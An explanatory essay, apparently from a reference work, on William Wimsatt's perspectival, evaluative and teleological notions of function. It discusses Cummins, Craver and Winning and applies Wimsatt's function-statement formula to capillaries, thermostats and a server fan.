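# Wimsatt's perspectival, evaluative and teleological functions, and the ascription of goals to machines

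## What it means to say that something has a function

The function of a thing is what it does or what it is for. The function of the heart is to pump blood, and the function of a windscreen wiper is to clear water off the glass. Doctors, biologists and engineers routinely make such statements, but philosophers have found them more difficult because "is for" suggests a purpose, and a purpose seems to need somebody who has it. Explaining things by their purposes is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal.

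In 1972, the philosopher of biology William C. Wimsatt published "Teleology and the Logical Structure of Function Statements", one of the first long analyses of what it means to say that something has a function. The paper is reputed to be the source of a distinction between three senses of "function". The word may refer to the role a part plays under a chosen description of a system (perspectival function), to working as it should (evaluative function), or to serving a purpose (teleological function). A thermostat or an AI system may have a function in one sense but not another, and people discussing the goals of machines easily shift between these senses.

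### Functions and other effects

To say that something has a function is to say more than that it has an effect. A beating heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and the same contractions produce both in every healthy animal that has a heart, yet hardly anyone would say that the heart's function is to thump. The philosopher Justin Garson uses this example in *Function and Teleology*, though he calls it hackneyed.

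Being useful is not enough to give something a function. Noses are useful for holding up spectacles, but that is not their function. Some astronomers think that Jupiter's gravity has swept up many meteors that would otherwise have struck the Earth, but Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, remarks that none of them has concluded that Jupiter's function is to shield the Earth. Order and regularity are not enough either, since crystals and the solar system have both but do not have functions. Bourgeois also notes that people ascribe functions to all sorts of human-made things (sentences, laws, buildings, professions), but in nature almost only to organisms, their parts and their behaviour.

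One also cannot find a part's function by removing it and seeing what goes wrong. Removing more spark plugs makes an engine sputter more, but it would be absurd to infer that the function of spark plugs is to suppress sputtering. R. L. Gregory used this comparison in 1962 to criticize experimenters who removed a region of the brain and assumed that its function was whatever the animal could no longer do. Wimsatt repeats it in his 1997 article *Functional Organization, Functional Analogy, and Functional Inference*, published in Evolution and Cognition.

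Biologists treat claims about function as hypotheses that could be wrong. Gazelles sometimes leap stiff-legged into the air when a predator is near, and zoologists have weighed several proposals about what the leaping is for. Palaeontologists have said that they need more data to tell whether the early feathers of theropod dinosaurs served for display or for keeping warm. There would be nothing to investigate if a function were just any effect that an observer found striking.

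### What an account of function has to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) lists three things that philosophers usually want from an account of biological function. Such an account should distinguish functions from accidental usefulness, let function claims explain something, and allow for malfunction. The entry calls these demands canonical but adds that not everybody accepts them.

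Garson counts explanation among the things that function statements seem to convey. For example, someone who says that the function of myelin, the sheath around many nerve fibres, is to help signals travel efficiently also roughly explains why the fibres have sheaths. Robert Cummins disagreed in *Functional analysis* (1975). He held that a function helps to explain how a larger system does something, and that how the part came to be there is a separate question.

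Even those who side with Garson cannot simply define a function as an effect that explains why the thing producing it is there. Suppose an odd heart sound leads a doctor to find a lethal defect in time to repair it. The sound partly explains why the patient is alive and why the heart is still beating, but it would be strange to say that this patient's heart has acquired the function of making noises. Garson himself raises the case as an example of how a theory can count too many effects as functions.

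The idea of malfunction is harder to do without. In glomerulonephritis, a swelling of the kidney's filtering units, the kidney can fail to clean the blood. Doctors still regard cleaning the blood as the kidney's function and say that the kidney is failing at it. This diagnosis makes sense only if there is something the kidney is supposed to do. For this reason, *Do ecosystems have functions?* places function among the concepts that separate correct from incorrect performance. With a camera, the standard obviously comes from the manufacturer, who made it to take pictures, but nobody manufactured the kidney. Garson asks in what sense the kidney is supposed to filter blood, rather than support hard deposits of calcium or do nothing at all.

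Cummins also rejects this demand. On his analysis, a heart with a hole in its inner wall, too leaky to keep an animal alive, lacks the function rather than having it and failing to perform it. The position is consistent, but it implies that doctors are wrong when they say, as they constantly do, that a defective organ is failing to perform its function. That is a fair reason to look for a better account before settling for this one.

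An account of function must also avoid the usual objections to teleology in biology. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed four: that it introduces a special life force, that it lets the future cause the present, that for both reasons it conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and that it attributes minds to things that have none. Life forces have gone out of favour, but the problems about time and minds remain. They are connected, because the easiest way to avoid having the future cause the present is to suppose that a mind already has the goal, even where there is no mind.

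A kidney must already be in the body before it can filter anything, so if filtering explains why the kidney is there, a later event appears to explain an earlier one. Purposeful human action does not raise this puzzle. When somebody exercises to be healthy, their present thought of health, along with their other beliefs and desires, explains why they exercise. Windshield wipers can be explained in the same way, since the manufacturer had clear glass in mind before fitting them. But applying this explanation to organisms requires someone who had the purpose in mind. Aquinas accepted that consequence and argued from it to God, comparing natural things that act for an end to an arrow that an archer shoots at a target. Kant, in one of the views he expressed on the matter, also tied purpose to a prior idea, and concluded that biologists may reason as if somebody had designed organisms but may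 not include the designer in their explanations.

Natural selection offers a way round both difficulties. Hearts exist now because hearts pumped blood in the past and the animals that had them left descendants. The pumping that explains today's hearts happened earlier, and no one had to think of it. This is the core of the etiological account (from the Greek for "cause"), on which a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. The account has trouble with new traits and inventions. As *Rethinking Biological Functions* objects, a new trait that helps bacteria to survive looks functional before it has undergone generations of selection, and a newly invented gadget may have a clear function with no evolutionary history.

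### Purpose, goal, artefact, selection

In ordinary English "function", "purpose" and "goal" are close to interchangeable. For machines in particular they need to come apart.

A purpose, in Wimsatt's broad sense, is the end at the top of an ordering of means and ends. In the *Evolution and Cognition* article he says that this concept has no connection with consciousness or intentional action and implies only that certain logical features of human purposes are present. The most important of these features is the ordering. *Function, Organization, and Selection*, a paper Wimsatt read in December 1970, describes how it arises in living things. Selection favours whatever raises fitness, so it also favours, derivatively, whatever promotes that, whatever promotes the promoter, and so on. The resulting chains of causes have the same form as the chains of means and ends in a human decision.

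A goal is the state towards which a system's own behaviour is directed. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if it reaches or keeps that state from varied starting points and despite disturbance. A system's goal is separate from what the system is for. A thermostat left at 30 degrees in an empty house will hold the rooms at 30 degrees through draughts and cold nights, even though this benefits nobody.

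Artefacts are things that people make, or adapt, for some use. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems (2025)* defines them more narrowly, as "objects intentionally made to serve a given purpose", and applies this definition to everything from spoons to satellites. The broader definition also includes a beach stone that somebody picks up and uses as a doorstop. Cases like this help explain why people disagree about whether an artefact gets its function from its designer or its users, since nobody designed the stone but somebody uses it to hold a door open.

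Selection is any process that keeps some variants and drops others because of what they do. Natural selection is the best-known case, but engineers who try several designs and keep one are also selecting. In his late essay *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, Wimsatt gives the same two tests for nature and technology: whether the new thing is better than what is now in use, and whether it is good enough often enough. The phrase "because of what they do" is needed, but it may not be strict enough. In 1970 Wimsatt asked what prevents anyone from saying that a chemical becoming more common in a mixture is being selected for. Simple molecules that catalyse their own production from a shared raw material would show growth curves, competition and extinctions much like those of living populations. He thought that selection was essential to explaining adaptation, but warned that saying the "magic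 words" was no substitute for an analysis.

### One strip of metal, three notions

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip made of two metals bonded face to face. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools, the strip bends back until it touches a contact and closes the circuit that turns the heating on. The strip has a function under each of the three notions.

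- Perspectival: in a description of the thermostat as an electrical switch, the strip's function is to open and close the circuit as the temperature changes.
- Evaluative: the strip is functioning if it makes and breaks contact at the temperature on the dial, and malfunctioning if, say, corrosion has stiffened it.
- Teleological: the strip's function is to help keep the room as warm as the people in it want.

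These three kinds of function don't always go together. Suppose the thermostat's contact sparks one night and the house burns down. An investigator who reconstructs the fire will describe the strip's role in it as letting the current jump. Under that description, the strip has a perspectival function that served nobody's purpose. Or suppose the strip has seized up in a mild week, when the room would have stayed comfortable anyway. The strip is malfunctioning, but the occupants are as warm as they wanted to be.

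The evaluative notion also adds a standard of performance, which no purely physical description contains. In Bourgeois's example, a mechanic can sensibly ask whether an engine valve seats properly, but if the same event is described as one piece of metal pressing on another, it makes little sense to ask whether it presses well.

### Wimsatt's project

Wimsatt's interest in what the parts of machines and animals are for is not surprising, given his background in engineering and biology. His short curriculum vitae (2016) records three years of physics and engineering physics at Cornell, then a year, from September 1962, as a designer in the adding-machine division of NCR. He returned to Cornell for philosophy and went on to Pittsburgh for his doctorate. Before finishing it, he spent about eighteen months at the University of Chicago on a fellowship in population biology, working with Richard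 Lewontin and Richard Levins. He taught at Chicago from January 1971 until he retired in 2009.

Wimsatt's 1971 dissertation was titled "Modern Science and the New Teleology I. The Conceptual Foundations of Functional Analysis". The paper on function statements, which he cited as "in press" that year, grew out of it and fills the first 80 pages of the 1972 volume of *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*. It derives a general formula for function statements, with a place for a purpose. He wrote most of a companion piece in May 1970 but did not publish it until 1997, when it appeared with new sections as the *Evolution and Cognition* article. He had held it back because he thought it described functional organisation from a "God's eye" point of view, too far from the way practising biologists work. In the late essay he calls this early work the foundation for his later work.

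Readers disagree about what kind of theory the 1972 paper contains. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, put it among "goal theories", which explain a part's function by the goal it serves. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* calls it perhaps the "grandaddy" of arguments that a function must have some connection with how the thing came to be there. The journal that printed it also published a discussion, *Wimsatt on Function Statements* (1977). In 1997, Wimsatt himself described his analysis as "fundamentally selectionist". He said it was the first systematic treatment of the selectionist idea and probably still the fullest, although most philosophers know the idea from Larry Wright (1973) and Ruth Millikan (1984). His analysis looks like a goal theory because its formula mentions a purpose but not history, yet he holds that the purposes of organisms come from selection.

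### The list of 1997

The text of Wimsatt's 1972 paper was not available to confirm the labels "perspectival", "evaluative" and "teleological", so this report uses working definitions based on his later statements. Those statements also include a different list of three.

In the *Evolution and Cognition* article, Wimsatt distinguishes several things biologists mean when they call something functional. He finds that some physiologists, and some biologists influenced by cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), mean that its presence contributes to the self-regulation of a whole it belongs to. Biochemists and molecular biologists tend to mean that it plays a causal role, under at least some conditions, in the operation of some system. Those who study evolution mean that natural selection favours or maintains it. Wimsatt adopts the evolutionary usage for biology. He argues that it applies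 at every level of organisation and that the causal-role usage is too unspecific to yield an interesting theory. He also argues that the self-regulation and causal-role usages, wherever they are interesting, can be treated as special cases of the evolutionary usage or of its generalisation beyond biology.

The two lists only partly match. Causal role is close to perspectival function, but Wimsatt's statement of it doesn't mention anyone's description. He credits only Stuart Kauffman, of the writers he cites for that usage, with making the causal role relative to a "perspective" on the system, which may come from theory or practical interest. He says that being selected for is the usage with the best claim to be called teleological. But it is only the biological case of something wider, since the thermostat's strip serves a purpose and is not a product of natural selection. None of the three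 notions is specifically about self-regulation, and a part's contribution to it could be a perspectival function, a teleological one or both.

The 1997 list omits the evaluative notion. The closest the article comes is to divide effects into functional, nonfunctional (selection acts neither for nor against them) and disfunctional (selection acts against them). This division sorts effects by whether they help or harm, not by whether a thing is properly doing what it is supposed to do. The thump of the heart, for example, may well be nonfunctional in this sense, but it is not a malfunction.

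In an endnote to the article, Wimsatt comes closest to saying how the perspectival and teleological notions are related. He writes that his generalised evolutionary sense amounts to Kauffman's perspective-relative role, restricted to perspectives from which the function can legitimately be seen as promoting some purpose. The heating engineer's description of the metal strip meets this restriction, unlike the fire investigator's.

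## Perspectival functions: a part's role under a chosen description

The heating engineer and the fire investigator give the same strip of metal different roles, and neither is mistaken, because they want to explain different things. A part's perspectival function is its causal contribution to something a system does, once someone has chosen which system and which of its activities to consider.

### What a perspective is

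In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) tentatively lists properties that perspectives share. A perspective supplies a set of variables for describing a system and a way of dividing the system into parts. The people who use it know that it leaves things out, but they can solve some problems without going outside it. Anatomy, physiology and genetics are perspectives on an organism, and they may divide the same organism into parts that don't match. Some perspectives are much narrower than a discipline, such as the "fate maps" on which embryologists mark what each region of an embryo will become. Wimsatt also includes the adaptationist perspective, from which biologists analyse parts by what selection favoured them for, so for him looking for evolutionary functions is one way among several of describing an organism.

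His Evolution and Cognition article gives the example of a mammal's peripheral capillaries. In the system that regulates body temperature, these small blood vessels widen and narrow, which changes how fast the body exchanges heat with its surroundings. In the circulatory system, they complete the loop that returns blood to the veins, and they let food, oxygen and waste pass through their walls. A physiologist studying heat loss and another studying nutrition will correctly give the same vessels different roles.

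Stuart Kauffman, whom Wimsatt credits with making roles relative to perspectives, was writing about how biologists arrive at hypotheses. In *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them*, Kauffman (1971) held that this process is often fairly reasonable, and rejected the idea that a hypothesis comes in a sudden and mysterious shift, like a change in how one sees an ambiguous picture. He examined the process through "articulation of parts" explanations, which account for what a whole does by showing how its parts work together. Such an explanation has to begin by describing the whole as doing something. Someone who describes the heart as a pump will look for chambers and valves, and someone who describes it as a source of heat will look at how the muscle burns fuel. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, also credits Kauffman with stressing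 that explanations of a thing's inner workings depend on a perspective.

### Cummins's analysis

Four years after Kauffman, Cummins reached a similar view by asking what scientists explain when they mention functions. He begins by noting that if a part's function is its contribution to the whole, the definition must specify which activities of the whole count, because every effect of a part contributes to some activity. For example, the beating of the heart keeps the circulatory system from being silent, and the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis.

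Three rules for choosing which of a whole's activities give its parts functions each run into a problem. Counting only activities that are themselves functions of the whole fails because the whole can get a function only from some larger whole, and eventually there is no larger whole. Counting whatever keeps the organism alive and healthy excludes the sex organs of some species of salmon, which have a function even though their working kills the animal. Counting whatever helps the species to survive deals with the salmon but not with pigeons. If flying stopped helping pigeons, or even harmed them a little, people would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly, and anatomists could still explain how the wings do it.

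Cummins concludes that a style of explanation, rather than any privileged end, makes talk of functions appropriate. The explainer breaks a system's complicated capacity down into simpler capacities, usually those of its parts, and shows how their organised exercise amounts to the complicated one. An assembly line can make a product because its workers and machines can each do a smaller task, and do these tasks in the right order. Each worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one that helps explain what the line can do. If the line makes two products, a skill that is irrelevant to making one may be his function with respect to the other.

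His definition has places for a part *x*, a system *s*, a capacity of the system to do *G*, and an analysis *A* of that capacity. Relative to *A*, the function of *x* in *s* is to do *F* when three conditions hold:

- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*;
- *A* appropriately and adequately explains how *s* is able to do *G*;
- *A* does so partly by appealing to *x*'s capacity to do *F* in *s*.

For the heart, *F* is pumping, *s* is the circulatory system and *G* is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body. People rarely mention the analysis when they say the heart functions as a pump, because everybody assumes the usual one. Cummins thinks this is why "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong even out of context.

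The definition fits what some biologists do. In *Function Without Purpose* (1994), the philosopher Amundson and the biologist Lauder compare it with the practice of functional anatomists. An anatomist may want to explain how a fish's jaw crushes things. If the explanation mentions that a certain muscle contracts and brings two bones closer together, then that is the muscle's function. The anatomist may have picked the jaw because the fish eats snails, but the snails play no part in the analysis. Finding that the fish also uses its jaws to make mating sounds might suggest new experiments, but it would not change the function already found for the muscle. Some anatomists go further than Cummins. Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert counted everything a muscle could do among its functions, including how it performs at 40 percent of its resting length even if it never shortens by more than 10 percent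 in the animal's life.

Craver finds an ambiguity in Cummins's summary of his own view. The function might be the capacity itself, or it might be that capacity's place in the larger system. For example, we can describe the heart as contracting, expelling blood, pumping blood round the circulatory system, or distributing oxygen and calories to the body. A heart can contract on its own, but it cannot expel blood if there is none, or circulate it without suitably arranged vessels. Likewise, somebody may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine. A perspectival function is a role in a larger system, so somebody who knows only what a part does by itself does not yet know its perspectival function.

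Cummins's "analysis" is narrower than a perspective, since a physiologist can use a single perspective to analyse dozens of capacities. Cummins also sets aside what designers and users intend, because the things scientists most want to analyse, such as brains and societies, mostly have no designer or standard use. Kauffman, as Wimsatt reads him, instead let practical interests help fix the perspective. Both accounts make a part's role depend on what someone sets out to explain, and neither requires the thing explained to be a purpose of the system.

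### Is this the broadest of the three notions?

Wimsatt's endnote describes a teleological function as a role seen from a perspective that fixes a purpose. If so, perspectival functions should include all teleological functions and some others.

1. Every contribution to a purpose is a contribution to something.
2. Fixing a purpose is one way of fixing a perspective.
3. Some perspectives involve no purpose.

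The claim about fixing a purpose needs a small qualification. Capillaries promote survival both by regulating heat and by feeding the tissues, so knowing only that survival is the purpose does not tell us which role is meant. Wimsatt's formula for function statements therefore has separate places for the system, the environment and the background theory. The argument still holds, because on his view anyone who ascribes a teleological function refers to all of these at least implicitly.

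People choose which of a part's many contributions to call its function, but the contributions themselves don't depend on people. A believer in the etiological account may object that history alone fixes what a thing is for, whatever anyone's perspective. *Internal perspectivalism* (Winning, 2020) quotes Bigelow and Pargetter, who complain that biological structures would have had their functions even if nobody had been there to take an interest. But on the perspectival account too, hearts contributed to circulation before there were physiologists to say so.

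Selection history may not pick out a single function either. Winning imagines mice whose hearing has evolved to pick up the distinctive sound of a hawk. A mutation then makes some hawks almost silent at that frequency, and the mice fail to hear them. Their hearing is failing at its function if selection favoured detecting hawks, but not if it favoured detecting noisy hawks, and the same history fits both descriptions. In a 2013 volume that he edited, the philosopher of biology Huneman argues that biologists have several methods for choosing between such descriptions, that the methods can disagree, and that the choice of method reflects what the biologists want to explain. He still thinks the facts of selection are real, but they don't always determine a single function by themselves.

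Tumour growth is the obvious example of a perspective that involves no purpose, but it is not the best one. An oncologist explaining how a tumour grows will give the vessels around it the role of bringing it oxygen, which serves no purpose of the patient's. However, the tumour's cells also compete, and the faster-growing variants spread, so there is selection of a sort inside it. Because Wimsatt's purposes are relative to a choice of evolutionary unit, someone could argue that the vessels promote a purpose belonging to those cells.

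Cholesterol's role in heart attacks is a clearer case, because nobody thinks a heart attack is for anything. Craver points out that heart disease and the hardening of arteries have mechanisms, with parts and stages that researchers can describe as they would those of a healthy organ. He says the larger system may be "adaptive or destructive". Clouds are a still clearer case, because they have a role in the water cycle, making rain, that neither a designer nor any process of selection gave them.

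In the main text of his article, Wimsatt seems to reverse the order when he treats causal roles, in all interesting applications, as special cases of his own purposive sense. The word "interesting" removes most of the conflict, because roles that promote no purpose may exist but be of no interest to someone building a theory of functional hierarchies, as he was. As a claim about science in general, it would be too strong, since medical researchers are interested in the role of cholesterol.

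### The broken valve

A heart valve stops blood from flowing backwards. When the valve tears, blood leaks back, but cardiologists still say that its function is to prevent backflow. The torn valve therefore seems to have a function without contributing to anything, which would contradict the argument's first premise. Cummins would deny that it has the function, as he does with the leaky heart.

Another reply is that a role need only hold under suitable conditions. Wimsatt writes that we attribute functions to objects because they exhibit certain behaviours "under the appropriate conditions", and Cummins treats a function as in part a disposition, which a thing may have without showing it. This accounts for idle parts. A boiler's safety valve may not open in twenty years, but its role is still to release steam if the pressure gets too high. The reply does not work as well for broken parts,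 because a torn heart valve will not hold blood back under any ordinary conditions. One could count being intact among the appropriate conditions, but that would describe what valves of that type do, not what the torn valve does.

Craver openly takes this view, holding that a broken part gets its role from the way parts of its type fit into a type of mechanism. This requires identifying the part's type without looking at what it does, which some philosophers have doubted is possible. Karen Neander claimed that no description of form alone could separate hearts from everything else. Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists routinely identify organs by their connections, fine structure and embryonic origin. For example, the muscle cells of a mammal's heart have electrical connections at specialised discs, so a microscopist could recognise the tissue even in a heart too deformed to pump. Craver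 makes the same point about a broken kidney, which still has its position in the torso and its connections to the renal artery and vein.

I think they are right about classification, but it does not settle everything. Craver says that parts of the type "generally (or preferably)" make the contribution in question. If "generally" means "in most cases", an epidemic that damaged most people's valves would change what valves are for. If the claim rests on "preferably", it assumes a standard of how the system ought to work, which belongs to the evaluative notion.

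The broken valve is not a counterexample to the argument if "contribution" keeps the same meaning throughout. The valve has neither a perspectival nor a teleological function if "contribution" means what this particular valve now does, and it has both if the word means what valves of its type do. One finds a teleological function without a perspectival one only by judging the valve's role by the individual and its purpose by the type.

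### Does everything then have a function?

Every object belongs to some system and has effects in it, so if a role under some description is enough for a function, functions seem to be everywhere. Winning, following another philosopher, calls this the "promiscuity objection". Besides Ruth Millikan's clouds, Amundson and Lauder list examples from other critics. Neander says that the movements of geological plates would have functions in producing earthquakes, and Elliott Sober says that a heart would have the function of giving its owner a certain weight.

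Cummins considers a counterexample to his own account. The parts of the circulatory system each make a sound, and together these sounds form a characteristic noise. The heart's ability to beat at different rates explains why the noise can vary in tempo. This is presumably true, but it hardly justifies saying that the heart is for making a throbbing sound. Cummins replies that such an analysis has almost no point. An analysis is worth more when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity it explains, when they differ from it in kind, and when the parts must be organised in a complex way to produce it. Explaining how a computer solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros does well on all three criteria, whereas the circulatory noise is just made of smaller noises. He admits that these criteria are a matter of degree and draw no sharp line between functions and mere effects.

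Craver objects that these criteria give only the symptoms of a good analysis. To say what organisation is, he borrows four conditions from Wimsatt for when a property of a whole is merely the sum of its parts' properties. Rearranging or swapping the parts does not change the property. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount. Taking the parts apart and putting them back together leaves it unchanged, and the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it. Craver's example is the volume of a glass of gin, which stays the same however one stirs it. The circulatory system is different, because a kidney cannot stand in for a heart, and the location of the parts and the order of their activities matter.

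This is an improvement because it gives a reason to reject some of the silly cases. The heart adds to body weight just as a measure of gin adds to what is in the glass, and a stone of the same weight would add as much. But clouds still count as having a function, because water circulates only if evaporation, condensation and rain happen in a certain order.

Amundson and Lauder are less worried by such cases. They say that scientists analyse only organisms and artefacts in this way, and that odd examples count only against somebody trying to define the ordinary word "function". Treating ordinary usage as a separate matter seems fair, but the claim about scientists does not. Climate researchers ask what clouds contribute to the Earth's temperature by reflecting sunlight and trapping heat, and the answer is neither simple nor trivial. It would be better to admit that clouds have roles, which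 does little harm provided nobody infers that clouds have purposes or can malfunction.

Heart sounds show why odd roles should not be ruled out in advance. Craver observes that the idea that the heart is for making noises seems absurd only until someone thinks of a system in which the noises have a role. In a medical examination, the odd sound that led a doctor to a lethal defect had a role and even served a purpose, though the purpose was the doctor's. Craver suggests that heart sounds may also have a role in the development of hearing before birth. Experiments would have to settle whether they do, and a good theory of function would leave that possibility open.

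Winning thinks that all such replies leave something unexplained. If "explanatory interest" means whatever scientists care about, the theory relies on their intuitions. If it means something more objective, defenders of the theory must say what that is and how generally to describe the part's task, which was the problem with the mice and the hawks. Winning instead places the perspective inside the system. On his view, a system has a perspective if it sorts things into types by responding to some differences and ignoring others, as enzymes do when they bind some molecules and not others. Having a perspective doesn't require a mind, and he distinguishes perspectives from Dennett's "stances", which minded beings adopt to predict things.

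To get from sorting to proper function, Winning imagines a factory in which some robots do the work while others patrol and send faulty workers for repair. The patrol robots respond to some failures and not to others, and this pattern sets the standard for the workers whatever an outside observer thinks. He finds a similar arrangement in cells, where certain proteins detect misfolded ones and trigger a response. The proposal is ingenious, but it is an account of what counts as working properly, so it competes with other accounts of evaluative function. It doesn't replace the outside observer's perspective for other purposes. For example, an engineer studying how the same factory wastes electricity might assign the robots roles that no patrol robot enforces.

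The promiscuity objection is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a function is just a causal role, but someone who thinks causal roles are only one of three things people mean by "function" can accept most of the objection.

### What the facts settle

The choice of perspective depends partly on a person's interests, but once they have chosen, they can be wrong about a part's role. Someone explaining circulation who says that the kidneys pump the blood is mistaken. Craver describes how researchers check such claims. A part has to be in the right place at the right time, with a suitable size and shape, and its activity must be neither too slow nor too late. Researchers also remove parts, move them or substitute one for another, and see what happens to the whole.

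A part's function also depends on the organism's surroundings. Cummins mentions the contractile vacuole, a small structure that keeps single-celled organisms in fresh water from bursting by expelling excess water. Some marine species also have one, though they tend to lose water rather than take in too much. A biologist who assumed that the vacuole must do the same job in both would be wrong, whatever perspective they chose.

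People can also criticise the choice of description itself. Craver warns that interests and biases can influence functional descriptions. He goes further in a later chapter, *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), where he holds that the causal structure of the world has no purposes in it and that functional descriptions rest on an observer's decisions about what matters. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, argue that he cannot hold this and also treat hierarchies of mechanisms as simply real, since functions help to determine what counts as a mechanism. If they are right, the division into levels depends on the observer, as the roles of parts do. Even then, a severed artery stops delivering blood whichever levels one recognises.

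Wimsatt judges whether something is real by whether people can detect or measure it in several independent ways. By that test, there is stronger evidence that a part is real if anatomists, physiologists and geneticists can all detect it from their different perspectives. He also warns against treating a successful perspective as complete. Haemoglobin does carry oxygen, but he says that researchers assumed this was the molecule's function and so were late to discover a region of it involved in transporting a form of nitric oxide.

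## Teleological functions: a part's contribution to a purpose

A part has a teleological function when something it does contributes to a purpose. For example, people say that haemoglobin is for carrying oxygen because an animal's survival depends on it. This claim goes beyond saying that carrying oxygen is a causal role haemoglobin plays under some description. Wimsatt tried to make such claims exact by writing down everything they refer to, including what speakers normally leave out.

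### The formula

In his *Evolution and Cognition* article, Wimsatt puts function statements into a standard form: according to theories *T*, the function of behaviour *B* of item *i*, in system *S* and environment *E*, relative to purpose *P*, is to bring about *C*. As an equation:

*F*[*B*(*i*), *S*, *E*, *P*, *T*] = *C*

Here *F* is a function in the mathematical sense. It takes the values in the brackets and returns *C*, the effect that people ordinarily call the thing's function.

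His worked example is the way a mammal's peripheral capillaries help to control its temperature:

- *T* is current physiological theory.
- *B*(*i*) is the widening and narrowing of the peripheral capillaries.
- *S* is the mammal's temperature-regulating system.
- *E* is any environment appreciably hotter or colder than the animal's normal body temperature.
- *P* is making it as likely as possible that the evolutionary unit to which the animal belongs will survive to some future time.
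- *C* is changing the rate at which the animal exchanges heat with its surroundings, so that its temperature moves back towards normal.

Biologists say only that the capillaries help to regulate body heat, and leave the other variables implicit. Wimsatt includes each variable because changing it alone can change *C*.

*P* does not specify the evolutionary unit, which may be a single bacterium, a breeding population or something larger. Survival also has to mean survival until some date, which *P* does not specify either. Wimsatt thinks that the biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins assumed too quickly that the date is one generation away. By 1997 he also doubted the phrase "as likely as possible", and preferred to say that selection finds solutions that are good enough.

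### Why behaviours come before objects

The formula has no separate place for the item. The capillaries appear only as the things that widen and narrow, since Wimsatt holds that objects have functions only because of what they do under the right conditions.

His main argument is about substitutes, which count as equivalent because they do the same job, whatever they are made of. Ordinary spark plugs and glow plugs work in different ways, but an engineer can design an engine to use either, and each will then ignite the fuel. Wimsatt also mentions computers that ran on flowing liquid instead of electric current. The US military built simple partial prototypes in the late 1950s because it feared that radiation would destroy the electronics in missile nose cones. A fluid switch in one machine may correspond exactly to an electronic switch in another, although nobody could swap them.

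"Behaviour" must be understood broadly enough to include resisting a load, since a wall holds up a roof without moving. A part can also have a function when its behaviour never occurs. Bigelow and Pargetter point out that most bees never use their stings, though stings still have a purpose. Wimsatt's phrase about the right conditions covers this case, since a sting would pierce an attacker if one came.

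Even if behaviours come first, people nearly always talk about the functions of objects. Wimsatt's explanation is that objects are easier to observe. Vesalius was dissecting bodies and drawing their parts in detail when physiology was still confused, and it was natural to look for one function per part. This often works for machines, because designers commonly split a task into steps and build a part for each. Wimsatt calls that practice unsophisticated and notes that computer designers had saved components by making single parts do several jobs.

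### A fan in a server

The formula applies to machines without any change. Take a cooling fan in a server, one of the computers that fill a data centre. The blades spin, and they spin faster as the processor gets hotter. Let *S* be the server's temperature-control system, *E* a room full of cool air, *P* the completion of the computations that the server's owner wants done, and *T* present-day physics and electronics. Then *C* is to carry the processor's heat out of the case. Changing one variable, and leaving the others as they were, changes *C*:

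| Variable changed | New value | Resulting *C* |
|---|---|---|
| *B*, the behaviour | The fan sends out an electrical pulse each time it turns | To let a controller detect that the fan has slowed or stopped |
| *S*, the system | The cooling system of the whole room | To push warm air into the aisle from which the air conditioners draw it |
| *E*, the environment | A sealed outdoor cabinet on a freezing night | To spread the processor's heat to the disks, which fail if they get too cold |
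| *P*, the purpose | Heating the greenhouse next door | To drive warm air towards the greenhouse |
| *T*, the theories | A mistaken belief that dust, not heat, makes processors fail | To blow dust off the processor |

Wimsatt allows that some behaviours have only effects that are useless or harmful relative to the purpose, in which case the equation has no result *C*. For example, the fan's humming does nothing for the computations, and in a vacuum its blades would move no air at any speed.

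The last row of the table differs from the others because a change of theory alters only what somebody believes about the fan's contribution, while a change of system or environment alters the contribution itself. Wimsatt's example is Aristotle, who thought that the brain's function was to cool the blood. The brain did not have that function even in ancient Greece. Wimsatt agrees that nobody should keep functions that rest on rejected theories, so it is best to read *T* as the causal knowledge a speaker is relying on. If that knowledge is wrong, the function statement will probably be wrong too.

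### The functional hierarchy

People want heat carried out of the case only because this keeps the processor cool enough to run at full speed. That speed lets the programs finish on time, which is what the owner is paying for. Wimsatt calls the arrangement of such contributions a functional hierarchy. In a diagram of one, each point stands for a behaviour, and an arrow runs from each behaviour to whatever it contributes to. The system whose operation promotes the purpose is at the top.

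A system's purpose determines the functions of its parts, and each part's function determines the functions of its own components. A part's success contributes to the system's success but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a fan can work perfectly in a server that fails because its disks have lost power.

If the points in such a diagram stand for objects, the diagram is not a tree, because some parts have more than one route to the top. The capillaries, for example, belong to both the temperature-regulating system and the circulatory system, and both of these belong to the animal. The philosopher Morton Beckner, who wrote about the functions of objects, therefore described functional organisation as a net. Wimsatt thought that nets in general had too few logical properties to be of much use. If the points stand for behaviours instead, the capillaries' two behaviours appear as separate points,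 each with its own route to the top. Their widening and narrowing is connected through temperature regulation, and their letting food and oxygen through their walls is connected through circulation.

The hierarchy contains only useful behaviours, but harmful ones help explain its shape. Viruses invade a body and turn its cells to making viral proteins. This is not functional, but it is the reason an immune system is, and someone who had never heard of infection could not make sense of an immune system. Likewise, the dust filter in front of a server's fan slows the air, and would be only a nuisance if there were no dust.

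A part's function also depends on whose hierarchy the part belongs to. In one species of orchid, part of the flower looks like the reproductive parts of a female bee. Male bees try to mate with it and carry the pollen away. The part therefore contributes to the orchid's reproduction, as nectar or bright colours do in other flowers. A biologist going by appearance alone might look for its function in the reproduction of bees, but mating with a flower produces no young bees.

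### One function at most?

Wimsatt considers the claim that there is at most one function once the behaviour, system, environment, purpose and theories are fixed. He calls this the uniqueness claim. If it is true, a functional hierarchy is a tree, because only one arrow leaves each behaviour.

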